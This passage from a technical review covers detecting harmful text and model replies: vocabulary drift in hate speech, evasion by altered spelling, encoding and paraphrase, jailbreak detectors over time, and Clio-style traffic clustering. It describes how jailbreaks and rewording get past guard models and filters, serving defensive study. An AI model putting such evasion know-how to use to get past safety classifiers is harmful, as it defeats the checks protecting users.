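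*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) is closer to the problem of detecting harmful replies, because its probes had to recognise replies that could lead to someone being injured. In three of the four test sets, each prompt had one harmful and one harmless reply, so a probe that recognised only the topic would do no better than guessing.

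Probes trained on 80 generated examples came within a few hundredths of the AUC they reached with 590. But the method needs more labels than this suggests, because Checkervarty also used a separate set of 290 real examples to decide when to stop training. A team with only five examples would not have such a set.

Checkervarty then trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on the other kinds. The typical AUC was 0.86 for generated examples and 0.75 for real ones. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing a new category of harm, but all the conversations fell under one definition of harm, and the kinds differed mainly in their setting, such as everyday dilemmas. None of the studies trained a probe on a few harmful replies from one category and tested it on a category that its developers had not anticipated.

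#### False alarms from probes

Other studies suggest that probes share some of the weaknesses of text embeddings. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports that probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful, and that a threshold chosen on one dataset did not suit another. *False Sense of Security* (2025) compares harmful prompts with versions that keep the structure but remove the harmful meaning. Both produced similar activations, which suggests that the probes had partly learned the structure.

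*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tests matched pairs of requests, such as one for help deploying malware and one for help analysing it. A harmful request can score higher than its harmless partner but lower than the harmless request in another pair, so no single threshold separates all the harmful requests from the harmless ones.

These three studies tested prompts. Model replies may be easier to judge because they show what the model provided, but a security researcher's malware analysis can share much of its content with an attacker's instructions. The harmless seeds should therefore include legitimate replies on the same subject, as in a case library.

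## What happens when vocabulary changes

Seeds and word vectors come from text written in a particular period, so they go out of date as language changes. Three kinds of change cause different problems.

People coin new words. *Inducing lexicons of in-group language with socio-temporal context* (de Kock, 2024) gives the example of "foid", a derogatory term for a woman among incels (men who call themselves involuntarily celibate). Word vectors trained before the term appeared do not include it, and the vocabulary used for masked-word prediction may not either, so the search step misses it.

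An existing word can also gain a harmful meaning while keeping its harmless one. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", which means a kind of ham and is now also a political insult. Word vectors trained before the change place it among foods. Vectors trained afterwards mix the two meanings, so the search may still miss it. If reviewers add the word to the list, the list will also flag harmless uses, such as recipes.

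Finally, a harmful word can fall out of use, or the people it targets can reclaim it and use it about themselves. Keeping a disused word as a seed does little damage because it finds almost nothing, but a reclaimed word flags harmless posts, and its nearest neighbours may add more harmless words to the list. In a case library, the old labels for such posts become wrong.

### Measuring how far a word has moved

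The usual way to measure a change in meaning is to train separate vectors on text from two periods and compare them. But two training runs can give the same words quite different numbers, even if their meanings have not changed. The vectors therefore need aligning first. In this invented example, the second run has swapped the two numbers in every vector:

| Word | First period | Second period, as trained | Second period, aligned |
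|---|---|---|---|
| snow | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| idiot | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| snowflake | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) |

Without alignment, "snow" seems to have changed completely, because the cosine similarity between its vectors from the two periods is 0. After alignment, that similarity is 1, and only "snowflake" has moved. The similarity of "snowflake" to its earlier vector is 0.8, and its similarity to "idiot" has risen from 0 to 0.6.

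A common method, which William Hamilton, Jure Leskovec and Dan Jurafsky used in 2016, looks for the rotation or reflection Q that brings the two sets of vectors closest together:

$$Q=\arg\min_{Q^{\top}Q=I}\ \sum_w \lVert Q\,v_w^{(2)}-v_w^{(1)}\rVert^2,\qquad \text{change}(w)=1-\cos\!\big(v_w^{(1)},\,Q\,v_w^{(2)}\big)$$

This works because most words barely change, so they determine the alignment. Q preserves the similarities within each period. In the example, "snowflake" changes by 0.2.

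Another option is to count how many of a word's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both periods. This needs no alignment, and the new neighbours give reviewers a hint of the new meaning.

Both measures can miss a code word if most people still use it in the ordinary sense. In the earlier example of "ice", suppose the share of uses about the drug rises from none to one in ten. The vector moves from (0, 1) to (0.1, 0.9), a change of only 0.006. If the share rises to half instead, the change is 0.29.

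Neither measure works for a new word, which has no earlier vector. A comparison of frequencies does. The weirdness index, which Florio, Basile and colleagues (2020), in *Time of Your Hate*, use to study the vocabulary of hate speech, divides a word's relative frequency in a specialised collection by its relative frequency in a general one:

$$\text{weirdness}(w)=\frac{w_s/t_s}{w_g/t_g}$$

w_s and w_g are the word's counts in the specialised and general collections, and t_s and t_g are the total numbers of words in each. To look for change in vocabulary, a team could use the latest month as the specialised collection and the previous year as the general one. A word with 30 uses per million this month and 3 per million last year would score 10. Words with no earlier uses need a separate list, because the formula would divide by zero.

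### Do classifiers get worse over time?

Florio and colleagues tested two classifiers on Italian tweets about migrants, Muslims and Roma. One was AlBERTo, an Italian version of BERT, and the other a simpler type called a support vector machine. They trained both on about 11,000 tweets from 2015 to 2017 and tested them on six monthly samples of about 2,000 tweets each. The table gives precision, recall and F1 for hateful tweets in the first and last months:

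| Classifier and month | Hateful share | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlBERTo, September 2018 | 32.5% | 0.600 | 0.535 | 0.557 |
| AlBERTo, February 2019 | 8.6% | 0.218 | 0.707 | 0.330 |
| Simpler classifier, September 2018 | 32.5% | 0.490 | 0.602 | 0.540 |
| Simpler classifier, February 2019 | 8.6% | 0.157 | 0.686 | 0.256 |

The lower share of hateful tweets is enough to explain this drop. That share fell by almost three-quarters, which lowers precision on its own. If AlBERTo had caught the same share of hateful tweets in February as in September and wrongly flagged the same share of harmless ones, its F1 would have been about 0.32. The same calculation for the simpler classifier gives 0.25, and both figures are close to the actual scores. Later papers cite the drop as evidence that classifiers fail to keep up with changing language, although recall rose.

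Florio and colleagues suggest that the hateful share may have fallen partly because the examples in the labelling instructions were out of date. If so, changing language affected the human labels as well.

They also retrained the classifiers on newer tweets. These are AlBERTo's results for February 2019, with the share of harmless tweets flagged calculated from the other figures:

| Training tweets | Precision | Recall | Harmless tweets flagged | F1, averaged over both classes |
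|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 11,000 from 2015–2017 | 0.218 | 0.707 | 24% | 0.587 |
| About 2,000 from January 2019 | 0.421 | 0.342 | 4% | 0.673 |
| About 10,000 from September 2018 to January 2019 | 0.356 | 0.539 | 9% | 0.679 |

Training on 2,000 recent tweets gave a higher average F1 than training on 11,000 old ones. However, the classifier trained on January's tweets missed about two-thirds of the hateful tweets, while the old classifier missed fewer than a third. Much of the gain in F1 may come from flagging fewer tweets, because January's tweets contained much less hate speech than the old training data. Raising the old classifier's threshold might have achieved part of that gain without new training.

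Florio and colleagues recommend training data no more than six months older than the text to be classified. In their experiment, adding the 2015–2017 tweets to the recent ones lowered AlBERTo's average F1 by 0.01 to 0.02 in four of five months. But they had no training tweets between about five and nine months older than the test tweets, so the experiment cannot show that the limit is six months.

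#### Newer measurements

Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o performed best, but its F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.60 for hateful posts and stayed at about 0.74 for harmless ones. Most of the other models also got worse at detecting hateful posts.

The share of hateful posts seems to have fallen here too, from about 50% to 29%, judging by the scores of one small model that called every post harmless. If GPT-4o's rates of correct detections and false alarms had stayed at their 2017 levels, this drop alone would have lowered its score to roughly 0.64 in 2022. Other causes, including changes in language, would then explain only about a fifth of its decline.

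A second experiment avoids this problem by using pairs of sentences with the same meaning. In each pair, one sentence uses a familiar word and the other replaces it with a word or sense that became current between 2020 and 2023, such as "doomscrolling". Of the 20 models, six changed their decision for more than 10% of the 341 pairs, and GPT-4o did so for 9.4%. Some of these changes might also have occurred with an older replacement word. Most of the new words were not insults, so the test measures how often unfamiliar vocabulary changes a classifier's decisions, not how many new slurs it misses.

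Results from other tasks make it plausible that the effect of time is real. *Building for Tomorrow* (2022) lists earlier studies that found similar declines in classifying topics, opinions and political ideology. In *No Time Like the Present* (2022), classifiers for news comments got worse as the time gap between training and test data grew, but mainly when the training data was older. Classifiers trained on newer comments did almost as well on old comments as on current ones, possibly because the news adds new vocabulary without discarding the old. The sharpest losses came when the COVID-19 pandemic brought in many new words at once.

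### Slang that stays put

De Kock developed a method called LISTN, which tracks words and users month by month, to find the slang of the manosphere, a network of anti-women online communities. The data consisted of over 4 million Reddit posts from April to December 2018. LISTN works as follows:

1. For each month, the program compares how often each user writes each word with how common the word is on Reddit in general.
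2. It finds a vector for every user and every word such that multiplying the two approximates the results of the comparison.
3. It sorts the users into five groups with similar vectors.
4. It multiplies each word's vector by the average user vector of each group. The word's score is the highest result for any group in any month.

The comparison in the first step uses the formula

$$\text{PMI}(i,j)=\log\frac{P(j\mid i)}{P(j)}$$

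where P(j | i) is the share of user i's words that are word j, and P(j) is the share in general Reddit posts. If "foid" makes up one word in a thousand for a user and one in a million elsewhere, the value is log 1,000, or about 6.9. The program replaces negative values with 0.

This method needs no seeds. On a test set of 1,803 words, just over half of them manosphere terms, it scored 0.77 on a measure that summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. Random ranking would score 0.52. Ordinary seed expansion with word vectors scored only 0.56, although it started from existing lists of manosphere terms. De Kock suggests that these seeds may have been too similar to one another.

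The test was somewhat unfair to seed expansion. Apart from terms on existing lists, the test words came from the top suggestions of LISTN and a frequency-based method, so seed expansion got no credit for good suggestions that neither method had made. The test also does not show that taking time into account helped. Comparing users in five groups instead of all together raised LISTN's score from 0.63 to 0.77, but splitting the data by month did not improve the frequency-based methods.

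The project produced a list of 455 new terms. De Kock then measured how much each term moved by adding up the changes in its vector from month to month:

$$\text{movement}(w)=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(1-\cos(w_t,\,w_{t+1})\big)$$

The manosphere terms changed less in meaning than other words of similar frequency, despite slang's reputation for changing quickly. De Kock attributes this to members having a reason to use the terms "correctly", since doing so shows that they belong. Many of the terms, such as "foid", may also have only one meaning, which would leave them less room to change than ordinary words have.

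This result calls for caution because the period was only nine months and the training method penalised large changes from one month to the next. The penalty applied to all words, so it probably does not explain why slang changed less than the rest, but it makes all the changes look smaller. The result also covers only how existing terms change, not how fast new ones appear, and the method left out any word with 20 or fewer users.

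#### A fixed list on Gab

A study of Gab suggests that a word list can keep working over time. Mathew, Illendula and colleagues (*Hate begets Hate*, 2019) used a list of 187 hateful words and phrases to study posts from October 2016 to June 2018. To check whether the list suited the whole period, they chose 50 highly hateful users from the first month and 50 from the last, then labelled 1% of their posts. The list's recall differed by only 0.01 between the two months.

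However, Mathew and colleagues had expanded the list with vectors trained on posts from the whole period, so it could already include words that appeared late. They also chose the users by a score that starts with people who used listed words and spreads through the network. Someone who expressed hatred only in new vocabulary would be less likely to get a high score, so the sample probably favoured the list in both months. A fairer test would build the list from the first month's posts alone and measure its recall on a random sample from the last month.

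### Old words with new harmful meanings

Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, looked for words that have become insults but kept a harmless meaning. They combined nine existing lists of offensive words and filtered them in stages:

| Stage | Words left |
|---|---|
| Nine lists combined | 21,263 |
| Removing very short words, plurals and words without a suitable Wiktionary entry | 6,696 |
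| Requiring both a harmless and a derogatory sense, and a moderate number of uses in old newspapers and recent posts | 2,503 |
| A small language model judges the definitions without seeing the word | 522 |
| Two larger models agree that the word's offensiveness has changed | 23 |
| Manual check | 19 |

In the fifth stage, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash judged the words twice, once in the role of an early 20th-century linguist and once as a modern linguist. Words judged offensive in only one of the two roles became candidates. The final list includes "snowflake", "karen", "curry" and "ratchet".

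The count of 19 words depends heavily on the filters, so it doesn't show that such changes are rare. When the small model was also given example sentences for the definitions, it kept 2,427 words instead of 522. In the next stage, two runs of the same large model had only about 20% of their words in common on average, and runs of the two different models had about 5%. Over ten runs each, one model proposed 48 words and the other 36. Only the 23 words that both proposed went on to the manual check, and the other 38 were dropped automatically.

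The manual check then removed "simp", "stan", "troll" and "yahoo". "Yahoo" is one of the code words from 4chan described earlier, and "simp" is among the most typical terms of one manosphere group in de Kock's data. A word can therefore matter to moderators even if it does not meet this project's criteria.

Franzese and colleagues chose five well-known examples in advance to test whether the filters would remove them, and all five survived. But the prompt for the early 20th-century linguist included one of the five, "snowflake", as an example of a word that was not offensive at the time, so its survival is weak evidence.

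The method could not find recently coined words, because every word had to appear at least four times in newspapers from before 1965. It also found no reclaimed words. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to the newspapers rarely printing slurs, which left little record of words that used to be offensive.

The list is more useful for testing other systems than for detecting hate speech. It defines both the harmless and harmful senses of each word, so a team could check whether its classifier mistakes a curry recipe for an insult. Agreement between runs was also low, so asking a language model once which words have changed is not a reliable way to update a seed list.

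### A list that updates through word vectors

*Evolving Hate Speech Online* describes an attempt to keep a word list current by seed expansion. The method started with 749 words and suggested others whose cosine similarity to a listed word was at least 0.75. People rejected 36% of the suggestions. The final list had 1,006 to 1,433 words, depending on the type of word vector.

The system then combines the list with a classifier based on BERT, which receives an extra input showing which listed words a post contains. The paper claims an accuracy of 95% "for most state-of-the-art datasets", but its own results reach that level on only two of six. The table gives the accuracy of the classifier that did best on those two:

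| Test set | No list | Original list | Updated list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues' tweets | 82% | 89% | 83% |
| Tweets from 2016–2017 | 84% | 87% | 85% |
| Implicit hate speech | 77% | 82% | 84% |
| HateCheck (short test sentences) | 81% | 92% | 93% |
| ToxicSpan (online comments) | 83% | 87% | 95% |
| ToxiGen (text written by a language model) | 85% | 95% | 96% |

Most of the improvement comes from having any list. The original list raised average accuracy from 82.0% to 88.7%, and the update added only 0.7 points. The updated list did worse than the original on both sets of ordinary tweets. The large gain on ToxicSpan is doubtful, because F1 was 0.89 with either list.

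None of these tests compares older text with newer text. The paper's main evidence of change over time is that Davidson and colleagues' classifiers were 90% accurate on their own data but 76% accurate on another collection. That collection dates from 2016 and 2017, about the same time as the original data, and has different labels, so the drop is better evidence that classifiers transfer poorly between datasets.

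In a trial on 76,378 random tweets from 2021 and 2022, the updated system flagged 663 tweets and a commercial moderation service flagged 678, with 598 in common. Most of the 65 that only the updated system flagged contained newer terms, such as "thot" and "karen". One of the 65 reads "typical sigma behavior", which many people would not call hate speech. The updated system also missed a tweet insulting "xenophobes and halfwits" because neither word was on its list, while the commercial service flagged it. Nobody labelled the whole set, so the trial does not show whether the updated system was more accurate.

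The system only adds words. Removing old ones is a suggestion for future work, so a reclaimed slur would stay on the list.

### How often to renew seeds and vectors

No experiment described here compares schedules for updating a seed list, so there is no well-tested interval between updates. The pandemic and the 4chan code words suggest that new vocabulary often appears in bursts, and a fixed schedule could add the new terms months late.

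A reasonable approach is to compare word frequencies every month, which takes little effort and can reveal new words before they have usable vectors. The team can wait to train new vectors on recent text and repeat the expansion until reviewers confirm that several of these words are harmful, or until an event changes what people are talking about. New vectors will help only once the new words appear often enough to learn from.

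Reviewers need to check the seeds separately, because new vectors do not show that a seed has become harmless. Every few months, they could read a small random sample of recent texts containing each seed and compare the share that is harmful with the share in the previous sample. They should keep old seeds that still work, since the news-comment results suggest that old vocabulary mostly stays in use.

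Almost all of this evidence comes from posts and comments written by people. For text written by a language model, repeating the checks is probably most important when the company changes the model, since its style and vocabulary could change suddenly.

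## What happens when authors reword to avoid detection

Unlike ordinary vocabulary change, rewording to avoid detection is a reaction to the detector, so an update that blocks one wording can prompt another. The 4chan code words were one such reaction, since they appeared after Google announced its moderation tools.

This makes test results harder to apply. A test usually measures how often a detector catches typical wordings, but an author whose first attempt fails can try another. If the detector catches each attempt with probability r, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

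$$1-r^{\,n}$$

If a filter has a recall of 95%, an author who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one past it. Real attempts are not independent, and a company may notice an account that keeps triggering its filter, but a recall of 95% still protects much less against a persistent author than it seems to.

Reworded text must still make sense to its reader. Language models can read many languages and encodings, so people have more ways to disguise a request to a model than a post meant for other people. When a model's reply is disguised, a user has usually asked for the disguise.

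### What each kind of rewording should defeat

The table shows what to expect from how each representation works:

| What the author changes | Word list | Word vectors | Text embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | Fails unless the list contains the altered form | Fail if the altered form is too rare to have a vector | Weaker, because the model sees unfamiliar fragments |
| Word choice | Fails | Can find synonyms, but often miss code words | Mostly work for synonyms, less well for code words |
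| Whole phrasing | Fails if no listed word remains | Fail if every remaining word is ordinary | Should work, if they capture meaning |
| Language or encoding | Fails | Fail | Can work for languages the model knows, but fail for encodings |

Text embeddings should therefore be the most robust to rewording, and paraphrase is the main test of this. An author can also combine several changes, but a single change that defeats all three representations is enough to avoid detection.

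### Altered spelling and encodings

In Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, four hate-speech classifiers judged 3,728 short, hand-written sentences. Five of the 29 groups of sentences contained hate speech with altered spelling, such as missing letters or extra spaces. Two of the classifiers were versions of BERT trained on different collections of tweets, and the other two were commercial products. The table gives recall for hateful sentences, calculated from the results for each group:

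| Classifier | Normal spelling | Altered spelling |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, first collection | 83% | 57% |
| BERT, second collection | 73% | 47% |
| Perspective (Google Jigsaw) | 95% | 76% |
| SiftNinja (Two Hat) | 7% | 13% |

SiftNinja missed nearly everything, so its results are little help in measuring the effect of spelling. The other three lost 19 to 26 points when the spelling changed. The real effect may be larger, because the normally spelled sentences include subtler kinds of hate, such as implicit insults. These results date from 2020 and early 2021 and don't show how current classifiers would perform. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the spelling tests to other languages, including Arabic and Mandarin.

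Altered spelling can interfere with retrieval in Class-RAG, Meta's system for checking image prompts against a case library. Chen and colleagues used a program to alter the test prompts in eight ways. The table gives their results for five of these alterations, using a measure that summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. The last row is the average for all eight, excluding the unaltered prompts.

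| Alteration | CoPro, same model without retrieval | CoPro, Class-RAG | I2P++, original library | I2P++, 1,691 cases added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.229 | 0.791 |
| Punctuation inserted | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.183 | 0.318 |
| Similar-looking characters | 0.697 | 0.805 | 0.165 | 0.549 |
| Typing errors | 0.811 | 0.877 | 0.211 | 0.742 |
| Words split | 0.881 | 0.910 | 0.234 | 0.613 |
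| Words merged | 0.905 | 0.927 | 0.261 | 0.815 |
| Average of all eight | 0.896 | 0.930 | 0.236 | 0.662 |

About half of the CoPro prompts are unsafe, so random ranking would score roughly 0.5. Replacing characters with similar-looking ones lowered the score from 1.000 to 0.805, about two-fifths of the way from a perfect score to a random one. Retrieval helped on these prompts, but Class-RAG's average lead over the same model without retrieval was only 0.005 on a second CoPro test set, which was meant to be less like the training data.

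The I2P++ results matter more for a new harm, because there Class-RAG depends on cases that reviewers have just added. Those cases raised the score by 0.56 on unaltered prompts but by only 0.14 on prompts with inserted punctuation. The classifier can evidently handle inserted punctuation, since it scored 1.000 on such prompts in CoPro. The gain was probably smaller because the altered prompts had different embeddings, so the search retrieved less suitable cases. Cases added to block a new harm may therefore do little against altered prompts.

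The program made these changes without checking whether they got past Class-RAG. An author who kept only the changes that worked would probably evade it more often.

Encoding a text can almost completely prevent text embeddings from detecting it, but it is also the easiest change to undo. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a classifier that uses text embeddings to check prompts. The classifier caught 7% of 100 harmful prompts written in a common encoding, and all of them when a program decoded them first. Decoding works only for encodings that the program recognises, and the test covered just one.

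### Paraphrase

*JBShield* (2025) tested a baseline that compares each prompt's text embedding with the average embeddings of known harmful and harmless prompts. Across nine kinds of jailbreak and five language models, the baseline's average F1 was 0.62, compared with 0.94 for the paper's own method, which looks for particular concepts inside the model. Flagging every prompt would score 0.67 if half of the test prompts were harmful. These jailbreaks do more than paraphrase a request, so the result does not isolate the effect of rewording.

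*Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (2026) tested five detectors on harmful prompts that a language model had partly paraphrased, tailoring the wording to each detector. On one dataset, three of the five failed to detect the harmful prompts even at the milder of two settings. The paper's own detector, HyPE, did best on every dataset. Paraphrasing can therefore defeat some detectors but not others, and a team cannot assume that its detector will catch reworded prompts just because it compares meanings.

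Ordinary rewording, with no attempt to deceive, can also change a guard model's decision about text written by a language model. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, had a small language model write replies and paraphrase them, then gave the replies and paraphrases to six guard models. They counted a reply as inconsistent if at least one paraphrase changed its rating between safe and unsafe. Of the replies that a guard model had confidently rated unsafe, 36% to 75% were inconsistent, depending on the guard model, compared with fewer than 1% of those confidently rated safe.

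These figures probably overstate how easily a single paraphrase evades detection, because each reply had several chances to change its rating. The unsafe group also seems to have been small, given percentages such as 50.00 and 75.00. The same small model wrote the paraphrases and judged whether they kept the original meaning, so some may really have become harmless.

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guard models to give all paraphrases of a reply similar scores. This cut the average share of inconsistent replies by 45% to 81%, depending on the guard model. The benefit was less clear for styles not used in training, such as legal language or pirate talk. For the larger versions of Llama Guard and Granite Guardian, fewer replies confidently rated unsafe became inconsistent, but more of those confidently rated safe did, rising from 19% to 27% for Granite Guardian.

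#### Storing each new wording

One response to rewording is to add every attack that somebody notices to a case library. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this automatically. It compares each prompt with stored jailbreaks and, if none is similar enough, with written descriptions of known attack methods. It also checks the model's reply. If the reply looks like the result of a jailbreak, the system adds the prompt to its store.

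The system started with an empty store and went from detecting 3% of jailbreaks to 80% after about 90 attack prompts. It learned attacks based on a fixed template after only a few examples. It did much worse on PAIR and TAP, two methods in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt, because the stored prompts differ too much from one another.

Chang and colleagues also replaced words in the jailbreaks with synonyms to make them less like the stored prompts. More of them got past the store, but the system as a whole caught slightly more than before, perhaps because the changes made the attack method easier to recognise from its description. This is good evidence for combining two kinds of check, but the rewording targeted only the store. An attacker who sees only whether the system refuses would look for wordings that get past both checks. All the attacks in these tests were prompts,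 and the target models were old and weakly protected.

### A detector that retrains on its own labels

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a detector keeps up with jailbreaks over ten months. The dataset has about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 real, harmless requests to a chatbot, dated from February to December 2023.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are partly simulated. Piet and colleagues took 76 jailbreak templates from a website where users voted for the ones that worked. For each day, they drew ten at random, favouring those with many votes or a fast-growing vote count, and combined each with a harmful request. Another 900 jailbreaks came from online forums and other sites and were checked by hand.

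The detector was a small language model trained on the first month of data, with human labels. Each week, it labelled the new prompts, and Piet and colleagues then retrained it on all the data so far, treating its own labels as correct. They compared it with a detector that they never retrained and with one that they retrained on the true labels. The table gives the share of jailbreaks missed at two false-positive rates:

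| Detector | Missed at 1% | Missed at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on true labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Without updates, the detector's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Retraining on its own labels worked as well as having people label every prompt.

Retraining a detector on the examples it flags works when attacks change in small steps. If the detector recognises a slightly altered jailbreak, adding that example to the training data helps it recognise the next alteration. Repeated seed expansion finds new slang in the same way. The weakness of both methods is that wrong labels also carry forward.

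The first labels therefore need to be good. When Piet and colleagues used only one week of human-labelled data, the retrained detector missed 2.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate, while a detector trained on the same week and never updated missed 2.0%. At a stricter false-positive rate of 0.3%, retraining reduced misses from 4.5% to 2.7%, but retraining on true labels reduced them to 0.2%. The good results came from a month of labelled data, which is roughly 2,400 prompts if they are spread evenly, so they are not evidence that the method works from five or fifty examples.

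Retraining only on the prompts the detector was least certain about also did badly. With half the data each week, the detector missed 2.2%, slightly more than without retraining.

The test was easier than detecting text from someone trying to evade the detector. The 76 templates appeared about 39 times each on average, so the detector had many chances to learn them. Jailbreaks changed during 2023 partly because AI companies trained their models to resist earlier ones, but Piet and colleagues state that they assume nobody was adapting to this detector. Their results measure how well a detector handles gradual change. An author who changes the wording completely after each update could remove the small steps between versions that the detector relies on.

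#### Testing what a prompt does

To find jailbreaks that look nothing like earlier ones, Piet and colleagues added a second system, which tests a prompt's effect instead of its wording:

1. A moderation classifier checks the model's reply, and the system continues only if the reply seems harmful.
2. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request inside it.
3. The system combines the suspected jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, each from a different category, and sends them to a small language model.
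4. If the replies contain at least five categories of harm, the system reports a jailbreak.

A prompt that works for only one request fails the last step, because its replies all fall into the same category.

On the main dataset, this monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful reply, with a false-positive rate of 1%, which is worse than the retrained detector. But on two kinds of automatically generated jailbreak that were absent from the dataset, monitoring caught 51% and 79% of those that produced harmful replies, while the retrained detector caught 10% and 14%.

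Using both systems together raised the share of jailbreaks caught from 99.8% to 99.9%, but also slightly increased false alarms. The gain is small because the main dataset contains few radically new attacks. Monitoring is probably more useful for finding new seeds, which reviewers can check and add to the detector's training data. But finding these seeds requires a classifier that detects the harm in the model's reply, which happens only after the reply is written.

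### Can fast updating replace a robust detector?

Peng and colleagues argue for fast updating because fixed defences have a poor record. Attackers have publicly broken some of the best ones within hours of release, and a decade of research on similar attacks against image classifiers has made limited progress. A company that blocks each new attack soon after it appears does not need to anticipate all of them. The paper's tests with variants of a single example suggest that a small change to a blocked attack would not be enough to get through again.

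How much damage an attack does before the company blocks it depends on how soon somebody notices it and how long the update takes. Suppose the company notices each successful use with probability q, there are u successful uses a day, and an update takes d days. If the chances of noticing are independent, the expected number of successful uses is about

$$N\approx\frac{1}{q}+u\,d$$

The first term counts the uses up to and including the one that the company notices, and the second counts those during the update. With ten uses a day and an update that takes one day, N is 12 if the company notices half of the uses and 110 if it notices one in a hundred. Cutting the update to an hour lowers N to about 2 in the first case and 100 in the second, so a faster update helps little if the company rarely notices an attack.

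In GuardrailAgent, the second check caught only 15.9% of the jailbreaks that got past the first check and produced a harmful reply, which gives an idea of how low q can be. At that rate, an attack would succeed about six times on average before the system learned from it. The true average could be much higher, because the second check will probably miss the same wording again if it misses it once. If nobody ever notices the attack, q is 0 and the system never updates.

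Peng and colleagues suggest paying people to report jailbreaks, which could raise q if well-meaning users find the same attacks as malicious ones. An attacker may also try a new jailbreak on something minor, such as getting the model to swear, before using it for something dangerous. That would give the company time to react, but an attacker who knows about the monitoring could skip the trial.

Even with perfect detection and instant updates, N is still 1, so fast updating is enough only when one success does little damage, as with insults or spam, or when an attacker needs a long series of answers. For more serious harms, the company also needs a detector that blocks the first attempt.

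## Harm categories that the seeds do not cover

Seed expansion cannot find a harm that resembles none of the seeds, however many rounds it runs. A search with a similarity threshold finds a harmful text only if a chain of sufficiently similar texts connects it to a seed. Suppose a company's seeds are all fake bank messages, and its chatbot has started encouraging people to stop taking prescribed medicine. A threshold low enough to connect the two would also bring in almost everything else the chatbot writes. Variant generation has the same problem because it copies whatever made the seeds harmful.

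Somebody therefore has to supply a first example. Users sometimes do, as when a bank told Sangfor about requests for help with gambling, but someone who wanted a dangerous answer and got it has no reason to report it. Investigators can trace an incident back to particular conversations, but only after the harm has happened. Random audits can find problems nobody suspected, but reviewers have to read a great many conversations when a harm is rare. Grouping all the traffic by subject lets reviewers look through a few thousand groups instead of millions of conversations.

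### Clustering all the traffic

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to do this for conversations with its chatbot, Claude. It works as follows:

1. A language model answers a set question about each conversation, such as what task the user asked for, and leaves out private details.
2. The program turns the answers into text embeddings and sorts them into clusters.
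3. A language model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and a summary.
4. The program arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad subjects down to thousands of narrow ones.
5. Analysts browse the result as a map or a tree, and can colour the clusters by properties such as growth or safety scores.

The second step uses k-means, which looks for k central points that lie as close as possible to the items around them. If x_i is the vector of conversation i and c_z(i) is the centre of its cluster, k-means tries to minimise

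$$\sum_i \lVert x_i-c_{z(i)}\rVert^2$$

K-means clustering starts with provisional centres, assigns every item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats. Nobody has to name a harm in advance. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio, their system that uses k-means, on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

For ordinary research, Clio discards clusters that come from only a few accounts or conversations, to protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how such a system can leak private information, gives a minimum of 50 conversations as an example. Anthropic's safety team runs Clio without this filter, and a few authorised staff can trace a suspicious cluster to the accounts it came from.

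#### How well Clio works

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 conversations on known subjects in several languages. Clio's clustering placed 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing, which suggests about 20 categories of roughly a thousand conversations each. The test therefore measures how well Clio recovers common subjects, which is much easier than finding a rare harm.

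In real traffic, Clio found a large group of accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. Clio also found accounts that used an identical complicated prompt for sexual role-play, and others that resold access to Claude. A classifier that judges one conversation at a time could easily miss this kind of coordination.

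The team also looked for Clio clusters where Anthropic's existing safety classifiers disagreed with Claude, which had rated how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5. The classifiers had often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and had flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. They had also wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. These disagreements are a useful source of new seeds, both harmful and harmless. But the method treats Claude's rating as correct, so a harm that Claude wrongly rated low would go unnoticed unless an analyst happened to read the cluster's summary.

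Anthropic used Clio to look for unforeseen harms after it released a model that could operate a computer, and again before the 2024 US elections. Most of the election-related activity it removed was ordinary campaigning, which its rules already banned. The other cases that Tamkin and colleagues describe in detail also broke existing rules. All these cases are good evidence that clustering can reveal new forms of known abuse, but weaker evidence that it can reveal a new category of harm.

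Rare harms are the main difficulty. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear about ten times in a run of 100,000. K-means would probably put those ten conversations in a larger cluster on a neighbouring subject, because giving them their own centre would hardly reduce the total distance between conversations and their cluster centres. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

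If the question in the first step covers only what the user wanted, a dangerous reply and a refusal of the same request end up in the same cluster. A team looking for new harms in model output would also need to ask about the reply.

### Why unfamiliar does not mean harmful

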